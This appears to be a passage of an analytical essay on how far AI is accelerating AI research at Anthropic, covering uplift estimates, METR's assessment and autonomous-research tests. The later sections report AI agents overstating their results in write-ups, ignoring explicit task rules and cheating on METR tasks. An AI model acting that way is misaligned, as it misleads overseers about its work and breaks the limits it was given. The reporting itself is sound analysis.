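The obvious weakness of the function is its built-in assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A low σ means extra code is of little use without more thinking and experiments, and a high σ means extra code can largely replace them. Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general function that lets σ vary. The table shows the results for three values of σ, assuming researchers divide their time as productively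 as possible.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

Uplift barely changes with σ, which measures how easily code can substitute for other work. METR's interactive chart, *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, illustrates why. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time away from coding, so coding must have become far more than eight times faster for total code output to rise eightfold. But that speed-up adds less value, because the other work limits progress. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more hours on it, so a smaller speed-up explains the same output and each increase in speed adds more value. When code output rises about eightfold, the two effects nearly cancel.

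The same reasoning casts doubt on a simple use of Amdahl's law, which assumes that code and other work stay in a fixed proportion. If they did, and coding had taken half of everyone's time, even infinitely fast coding could only double the output of both. An eightfold rise in code means the mix of work has changed a great deal. When half the work runs eight times faster, Amdahl's law gives a gain of 1.8 times, compared with Kwa's 2.83. The difference is the value of the extra code that people choose to write. Assuming a fixed mix can therefore underestimate the gain if the extra code is useful.

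The replies mainly discussed whether it is useful. Kwa acknowledged that AI may take more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers, ten developers who worked both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold, which lowers the uplift to about 2.1.

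Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the remaining code might have very little value. Useful code would then have increased about 2.7-fold, and the uplift would be about 1.6. Rush found an uplift of 2 plausible but thought Kwa was inferring too much from a single number.

Other readers doubted that the code served research. One thought that most of it was for products such as Claude Code, and that people might write more code because it is a visible measure of their contribution. A developer who builds software with agents said they could test many more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. If AI research works the same way, faster coding helps researchers reject bad ideas sooner but doesn't help them find better ones.

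Kwa still thought an uplift above 2 was likely, with a central estimate of about 2.5. The timing of the rise in code per person is one argument for this. Output was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Claude was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa didn't think newer models were much wordier, so wordiness explains little of the later rise. The later code may still have been less valuable, since line counts don't measure value. Anthropic could check by having people or models grade a sample of old and new code for its usefulness to research.

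### Faster labour and faster progress

Anthropic's staff survey had produced a median of about four times, higher than Kwa's figure. In April 2026 Redwood Research argued that it was unclear what the survey's number meant, and that on one natural reading the number would be extraordinary.

On that reading, AI would be as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff, without AI, do four hours of work every hour without tiring. Redwood calls this a fourfold serial labour acceleration, which is the same quantity as Kwa's researcher uplift. It is much more useful than a fourfold increase in staff, because four people can't finish a chain of experiments four times as fast as one person if each experiment depends on the last, and they have to spend time keeping one another informed.

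Redwood's own low-confidence guess was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It also suspected that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. A survey respondent could honestly answer "four times" while thinking only of the tasks she does with Claude, many of which she would never do without it.

A reader of Redwood Research's post pointed out that even the strict definition isn't quite fair to AI. People who worked four times faster would still write less code than people who have Claude, because writing it by hand would still take a lot of time. They would spend the extra time on other things, so the comparison has to weigh different kinds of output against each other, which is hard to do in a quick survey.

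Redwood then separated faster labour from faster progress. It estimated the speed of AI R&D as

(labour acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

If labour becomes four times faster and compute stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times faster. This research improves algorithms, but models also improve because companies train them on more compute each year. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress is ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75, times as fast as before.

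The table applies the same conversion to the other figures.

| Labour speed-up | Origin of the figure | AI R&D | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Illustration in which only the work Claude leads runs faster | 1.16× | 1.10× |
| 1.55× | Redwood's guess | 1.27× | 1.18× |
| 1.8× | Illustration in which "collaborates" work also runs faster | 1.38× | 1.25× |
| 2.83× | Kwa's calculation before any discounts | 1.77× | 1.51× |
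| 4× | Anthropic's survey, read strictly | 2.15× | 1.75× |
| 5.3× | The amount needed to double the pace | 2.50× | 2.00× |

An older essay, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, reached similar numbers with a different method. It credited software with only two fifths of AI progress and subtracted a "tax" for compute shortages that grows as labour speeds up. It estimated that speeding up labour threefold would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, and Redwood's newer formula gives 1.55. For a tenfold speedup the estimates differ more, with 3.2 from the essay and 2.7 from Redwood's formula.

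The exponent of 0.55 is the weakest part of the newer formula. Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With an exponent of 0.3, fourfold labour multiplies the pace of AI progress by 1.3, and doubling the pace requires a labour acceleration of about 21 times. With an exponent of 0.7, fourfold labour multiplies the pace by 2.1, and doubling it requires an acceleration of about 3.7 times.

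This range matters for a dispute between Redwood and Anthropic over how much uplift would double overall progress. Anthropic had written that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40x if the observed uplift is 4x. Redwood was very sceptical and put the threshold at about 5x. It understood the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to imply about 8x. In Redwood's formula, Anthropic's statement corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25, just outside the range that Redwood allows. Anthropic's position therefore implies that compute limits research much more than labour does. That is possible, but Anthropic had not published a model to support it. Redwood's alternative explanation was that the survey recorded a general impression, so its numbers don't correspond to any definite amount of labour.

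According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's risk report from August, the month the 26% figure covers, described internal research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. Both illustrations and Kwa's estimate are compatible with that.

### Working backwards from progress

The conversion also works in reverse. After METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, Ajeya Cotra asked how much faster researchers would have to be working if AI was the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

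*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the estimate that algorithms would have to improve about two to three times faster to double overall progress. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to perhaps ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and researchers then need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 times, which Cotra found surprisingly close to that estimate. Their reports are weak support because people often misjudge their own productivity.

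These figures are far above the 1.3 and 1.8 times in the two illustrations. If a tenth of the work is unaffected and the work that Claude leads runs ten times faster, then by Amdahl's law the "collaborates" work must also run about ten times faster for the labour gain to reach 5.3 times. A total gain of ten times would require the other nine tenths of the work to take no time.

If AI has doubled the pace, people must be getting very large gains from work they still direct closely, or the mix of work must have shifted towards tasks where Claude is most useful. Claude may also help considerably with tasks the index places below "collaborates".

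## METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving

On 5 November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR tried to measure how quickly Anthropic's research produces better models, whereas Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates who does the research.

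### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's own list, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

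*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models. METR's own capability tests used public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results two weeks later in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. An outside check would have been useful because the September figures for safety compute, 6% and 12%, come from Anthropic itself.

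The redactions matter more because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

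METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR wrote that they still have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The evidence it couldn't discuss may not be decisive. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also significantly uncertain.

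### Turning benchmark scores into a pace

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of its tasks and later models solve nearly all of them.

The ECI gets around this with item response theory, a method that test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale. In a simple version, the model's expected score on the benchmark is

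expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*))),

where *k* describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With *k* = 1, a model one unit better scores 73%. The software finds the values of *C*, *D* and *k* that best fit all the known results, and it doesn't need every model to have taken every test.

The course page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's version, the AECI, as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Relatively few results link these to Epoch AI's public data, so an AECI score isn't directly comparable to a public ECI score.

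To look for acceleration, METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models against time and fitted two straight lines that meet in October 2025. If *t* is the number of years since then, the fitted score is

*a* + *bt* before October 2025 and *a* + *rbt* after it,

where *b* is the earlier rate of improvement and *r* is the slope ratio. A ratio of 2 means that scores rise twice as many points a year as before. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date on which most employees got access, which put them on the same timeline as the public ones.

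METR's central estimate of *r* was 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum thread that includes several new fits to METR's graph, reports that the later line rises about 29 points a year. The earlier rate must then have been about 15 points a year.

### How uncertain the doubling is

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8×) |
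| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised it |

Most of the team agreed with the overall judgement, which also relies on evidence that METR couldn't publish. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. Brinsa reports that changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty can move the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

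This assumption matters because nobody can directly observe how much harder one difficult benchmark is than another. Suppose a company's best model improves from 100 to 110 points in one year and from 110 to 130 in the next, so the rate of progress appears to double. A different assumption about difficulty could halve all distances above 110 without changing the order of the models. The second year's gain would then also be 10 points, and the acceleration would disappear.

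Models are also approaching the maximum score on the benchmarks, which METR acknowledges. In the formula above, with *k* = 1, a model three units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 95% and a model four units above it scores 98%. That unit of progress adds only three percentage points, compared with 23 for a model that starts level with the benchmark's difficulty. A few faulty questions can hide a three-point change.

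METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later improvement look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the other companies' scores a less reliable measure of what their models can do. The first explanation would reduce the estimate for Anthropic, while the second would leave it mostly unchanged.

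### A jump or a steeper trend

The lines are fitted to few models. In the spring, Anthropic fitted its earlier trend to only eight. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead at the old rate, while Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. At the time, Mythos Preview could have been one unusually good model rather than the start of faster progress.

Suppose Anthropic's models had improved by 15 points a year, jumped six points once, and then continued at 15 points a year. By March 2026, five months after the jump, they would have gained about 12 points including the jump, the same as with a steady rise of 29 points a year over those months. By October 2026, the total gain would be 21 points with the jump and 29 with the steady rise, so the later models make it possible to distinguish the two.

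Several of those models were unreleased. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump, but that the internal models rule this out. Adding recent internal models also raised the estimated slope ratio to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

dprkay found that a mixture of the two also fits well. With a jump at Mythos, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use it, the ratio is 1.69. dprkay's own guess is that progress ran about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace. This is plausible, but the uncertainty in each score is large enough to make such a late change hard to see.

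### How METR attributed the speed-up to AI

METR first considered training compute, because companies can get better models by training them on more chips. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster. If Anthropic had tripled its training compute every year both before and after October 2025, that growth would already be part of the old trend. METR saw internal figures on training compute and was confident that faster growth in it had not caused the acceleration. This is the firmest step in the argument, although outsiders can't repeat the check.

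The remaining possible causes are better algorithms, better data, more researchers and AI assistance. METR judged that causes other than AI probably contributed heavily to the speed-up in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain. The figure is a share of the increase in pace, so if Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it would have been improving them about 1.2 times as fast without AI.

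There is little visible evidence for the 80% figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. The estimate that the best internal model made staff about 12 times faster came from informal Slack polls, in which people voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the estimate as very loose evidence.

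Other interviews suggest a smaller role for AI. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role. METR may have had better evidence, but the public evidence that progress accelerated is much stronger than the public evidence of what caused it.

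### Experiment compute and reasoning models

METR's finding about training compute may leave out the compute that researchers use for experiments, which can also speed up progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and concludes that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50%.

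Redwood Research's formula, which Tadepalli uses, shows how this could happen. Labour has an exponent of 0.55, so if labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the proportional gain. If only 80% of the acceleration comes from AI labour and the compute Anthropic added to match it, AI labour's share falls to 44%.

Whether to subtract the compute depends on the purpose of the estimate. An estimate of what would happen if AI assistance disappeared should probably count compute that Anthropic added because of AI as part of AI's effect. If the purpose is to choose what to regulate, the estimate should separate the effect of added compute from that of AI assistance, and Tadepalli concludes that limits on R&D compute would be more useful than METR's figure suggests. Either way, growth in experiment compute can explain a faster trend only if it exceeds its old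 rate.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation for the faster improvement that doesn't depend on AI helping with the research. Models that reason at length before answering arrived in 2024, and companies trained them with large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several shapes of trend, including one that gives reasoning models their own trend line, and found that progress across the industry was faster after they appeared. In a comment on METR's assessment, posted in a thread started in 2024 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic had no such break until late 2025, when its rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

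OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have doubled their pace of improvement once, at different times. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier might be moving four times as fast as it originally did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning models a year later than OpenAI.

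This objection seems the hardest to answer from public evidence. It is compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered a great deal in late 2025, and METR listed an unusually slow earlier rate as one reason its estimate could be too high. But nostalgebraist's explanation also covers the months since then, because OpenAI's faster trend continued after 2024 without much help from agents. METR's reasons for thinking that AI had become the main cause by October 2026 are largely redacted.

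Todd found a related problem in the revenue of frontier companies in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Their revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total. An industry-wide trend can also steepen when a company that is improving faster takes the lead. METR's figure of 1.9 avoids this problem because it compares Anthropic with its own past.

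### Who expected less

The estimate surprised many people who follow AI closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay that predates the announcement of Mythos, put the speed-up in research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Even if that applied to all research labour, Redwood's formula would put the speed-up in overall progress at only about 1.2 times.

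Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thought people inside the companies had been giving similar warnings for some time. Six weeks before the assessment, the system card for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is weaker than evidence that acceleration will continue, since a bottleneck may appear only once everything else has sped up. Anthropic redacted the details of this analysis, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR looked or what it found.

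### What Anthropic's risk reports left out

Anthropic also discusses AI's effect on its research in its risk reports, and METR reviewed the relevant section of two of them. Both times METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but criticised how Anthropic presented the evidence.

The February report argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. It relied largely on a survey of 16 staff, so each answer counted for about six percentage points, and Anthropic had recorded one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

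METR also recommended that Anthropic report other evidence that could give earlier warning. The R&D Automation Index partly provides such evidence. METR noted in its updated review that the February report had also relied on internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, but Anthropic hadn't made these public.

By August, Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. Publicly, it wrote that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa.

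METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was true of the central estimate, but readers would probably have taken it to mean that Anthropic was some way from doubling its pace, when the company thought it might already have done so.

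The report covered events up to 15 July, and its evidence included at least one unreleased model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz mentions a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2, which was unreleased, scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Someone who judged Anthropic's position only by its public models would have underestimated it.

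### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. In the version in force since July 2026, as Cotra describes it, two conditions have to hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
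- AI's automation of AI R&D is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

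That basis is within the policy, which allows for either observation or expectation. But it means the announcement doesn't confirm METR's estimate, because Anthropic could expect to double its earlier pace within months while believing that current models hadn't yet done so.

METR's figures can be compared only roughly with the policy's threshold. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and called the link to broader capabilities uncertain, whereas the policy refers to capabilities overall. The policy also compares current progress with the fastest sustained past rate, not the average. If Anthropic's models had improved by an average of 15 points a year before October 2025 but by 18 points a year during the fastest sustained stretch, the current rate of 29 points would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest sustained rate. The second condition is much easier to meet,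 since AI could be a plausible cause even if its share were well below 80%.

### Comparison with Claude's share of the work

METR doesn't mention the R&D Automation Index in its summary of the data it received. METR also reviewed data on how Anthropic uses AI, which may include some of the records used to calculate the index. But its estimate of the pace of improvement comes from model scores and doesn't depend on the index.

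Anthropic's models began to improve faster around October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of the AI R&D work in February 2026, before reaching 26% in August. Work that Claude led therefore can't have caused the early part of the acceleration. This is consistent with METR's account, which attributes much of the change in late 2025 to other factors. Claude may also have helped through tasks that people still directed closely.

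Models take months to build, so Claude's work in August would mostly affect models released in the autumn or later. If Claude's growing share of the work speeds up progress, the AECI trend should have become steeper again during 2026. METR uses a single line for the period after October 2025, which can't show a change in slope. dprkay's guess that the pace rose from about 1.5 to 2 times would fit a steepening trend better, but more models are needed to support it.

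The table below compares the sizes of the two results. It uses Redwood's formula to calculate the gain in research labour needed if AI caused 80% of the acceleration. The last column applies Amdahl's law to August's mix of work, assuming that the percentages are shares of the time the work took before AI, that work Claude leads runs ten times faster, and that work below "collaborates" hasn't sped up.

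| Overall pace | Pace without AI | Labour speed-up needed from AI | Speed-up needed on "collaborates" work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.06× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 2× | 1.2× | 3.5× | 4× |
| 3× | 1.4× | 6.1× | 17× |

The low end of METR's range is easy to reconcile with the index. For the central estimate to be right, people would have to do closely directed work about four times as fast with Claude as without it. That is high, but within the 1.5 to 13 times METR found for its own staff's tasks. At the high end, the "collaborates" work would have to run 17 times faster, which is hard to believe when a person still makes the decisions. A threefold pace would more likely mean that other factors contributed more than 20%, or that the formula underestimates the value of faster labour.

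METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding of no fully autonomous work on its July task list. Some researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life", early indications that such contributions could come soon.

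## Tests of how well AI does research without human direction

At AL5, AI does a whole task with little or no human involvement. Anthropic found no such work on its July list, but its index records what staff had Claude do, which may be less than Claude could have done. In 2026, several groups tested more directly what AI could do alone by giving it a research problem, leaving it to work and judging the result. AI did well when people had already turned the problem into a score to improve, but badly when it had to work out what a good answer would look like.

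### Starting from an open question

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's method would have raised it to 51.5 and Fable 5's to 50.2.

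People had chosen the problem knowing that it had a good answer, which researchers usually don't know when they start. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which would have misled a manager who relied on them. Two newer models came closer to solving the task, but the human method was already in their training data, so their results partly measure memory rather than invention.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, and that paper's authors graded what the agent produced. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation and prefer it to blind peer review, which is overstretched and partly a matter of luck.

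The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. The agents dropped their most ambitious research targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to use AI self-review tools and how long the paper could be. A further experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reproduced the failures.

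Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be harsh in grading an approach that differs from their own. But the logs show that the agents retreated early from ambitious targets, and that evidence doesn't depend on the grades. People gave the agents a good question, and the agents had the engineering skill to pursue it, but they lacked the judgement to notice that their approach wasn't working well enough and try another.

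METR's capability update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that call for this kind of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can check the answers to either task. Reinforcement learning has greatly improved models at coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm.

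Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers' first ratings agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, so Anthropic had them discuss their scores and kept the pairs they felt confident about. It estimates that people agree with the final answers 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with them 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5's score is well below the human one and only just distinguishable from guessing.

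### Choosing experiments for a given problem

Models do much better once someone has chosen the problem and defined success. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and learn from the results. Each of its eight tasks comes with data, a scoring program and a clear goal. The tasks range from selecting training data to making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test plans the experiments, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries them out on a single Nvidia H100 chip. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

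Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. They could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. The standard for the models was the best of the few human attempts on each task.

The main measure is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = chip time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needed to reach it.

A model has a multiplier of 2 if it takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

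The quality of the models' final results has grown much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no significant acceleration. The two trends are compatible because most runs improve quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose an expert works for 40 hours and gets 95% of the way to her final score in the first 10. A model that takes 40 hours to get 95% of the way has a multiplier of 0.25 (10 ÷ 40), while a model that matches her final score in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. The second model's score is only about 5% higher, but its multiplier is four times as high. The multiplier of 2.3 therefore means that Opus 5.5 can reach an expert's result with much less computing, not that its final result is 2.3 times as good.

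Jaffe and Sherburn also had Fable 5 check 540 of the models' official submissions against the literature for new ideas. It found no new components in those submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts hadn't invented anything on these tasks either, so the comparison doesn't show that models are less original than experts. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified one. A researcher can therefore do well on these tasks by adapting known methods, which is also how Favaro and Clark describe most AI progress.

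The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices in a training run), so it could easily mistake luck for progress. Models have also improved slowly at predicting the results of experiments, a skill that would let them skip some experiments. On the current trend, they would not close 90% of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible forecast until October 2030.

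The scoring program was an important part of what people supplied. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the program and its scores on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and it probably exaggerates the model's disadvantage because the experts could always see their scores. But researchers at a frontier company often have to decide how to measure progress first, and the main version of the test leaves out that step.

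Better models also help people who stay involved. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The two models span much of the period in which Claude's share of Anthropic's work rose. The task was well specified and a person worked on it throughout, and a large gain of this kind can leave a task at AL3.

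### From a small model to a production model

All TasteVal tasks fit on one chip, and a method that improves a small model may not improve a large one. Anthropic saw this in April 2026 with its automated alignment researchers, Claude agents that did research on making AI systems behave as intended. The agents did well on small models, but their method didn't carry over to a production model.

The agents had improved the score they were given, but the score turned out to be a poor guide to what Anthropic ultimately wanted. Testing every idea on a production model would avoid this problem but take a great deal of compute. Someone therefore has to judge which small-scale results deserve a large-scale test, and this is one of the harder decisions to leave to a model that tends to overstate its results or doesn't check whether they are due to luck.

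AI can carry out a large piece of model training when the procedure is familiar. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously post-trained Luna, a smaller model, from a fairly underspecified prompt. Post-training is the stage after pretraining, when a model learns skills such as following instructions and solving problems. A person still decided to create Luna and asked for the work, but the work itself seems close to AL5.

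OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) nevertheless placed Sol, Luna and a third model, Terra, below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The two facts are consistent, since applying a company's existing methods to a smaller model is much easier than finding better methods for the next large one.

### Why longer tasks are harder to measure

METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete, grew so quickly that METR began to run out of tasks that were hard enough. In January, METR (2026) wrote that its latest suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do.

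With so few hard tasks left, the estimates became imprecise. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours at 50% reliability for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. Cotra also pointed out that METR often has to guess how long the longest tasks would take a person, because nobody has timed a person doing them.

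Errors in the human times affect the length of a time horizon more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data under several different assumptions, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The trend could also be biased if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test.

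When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon also depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. For instance, discarding a run in which a model cheated gives a longer horizon than counting it as a failure.

For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some abilities kept growing exponentially. Longer tasks make it possible to measure greater ability, but timing people on them is expensive, and open-ended tasks need expert graders, who may disagree with one another. The work most relevant to AL5 is therefore the hardest to test, and a precise horizon for well-specified tasks is no substitute for testing it.

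### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. On Anthropic's scale the intern would work at AL3 or AL4, since people still direct it.

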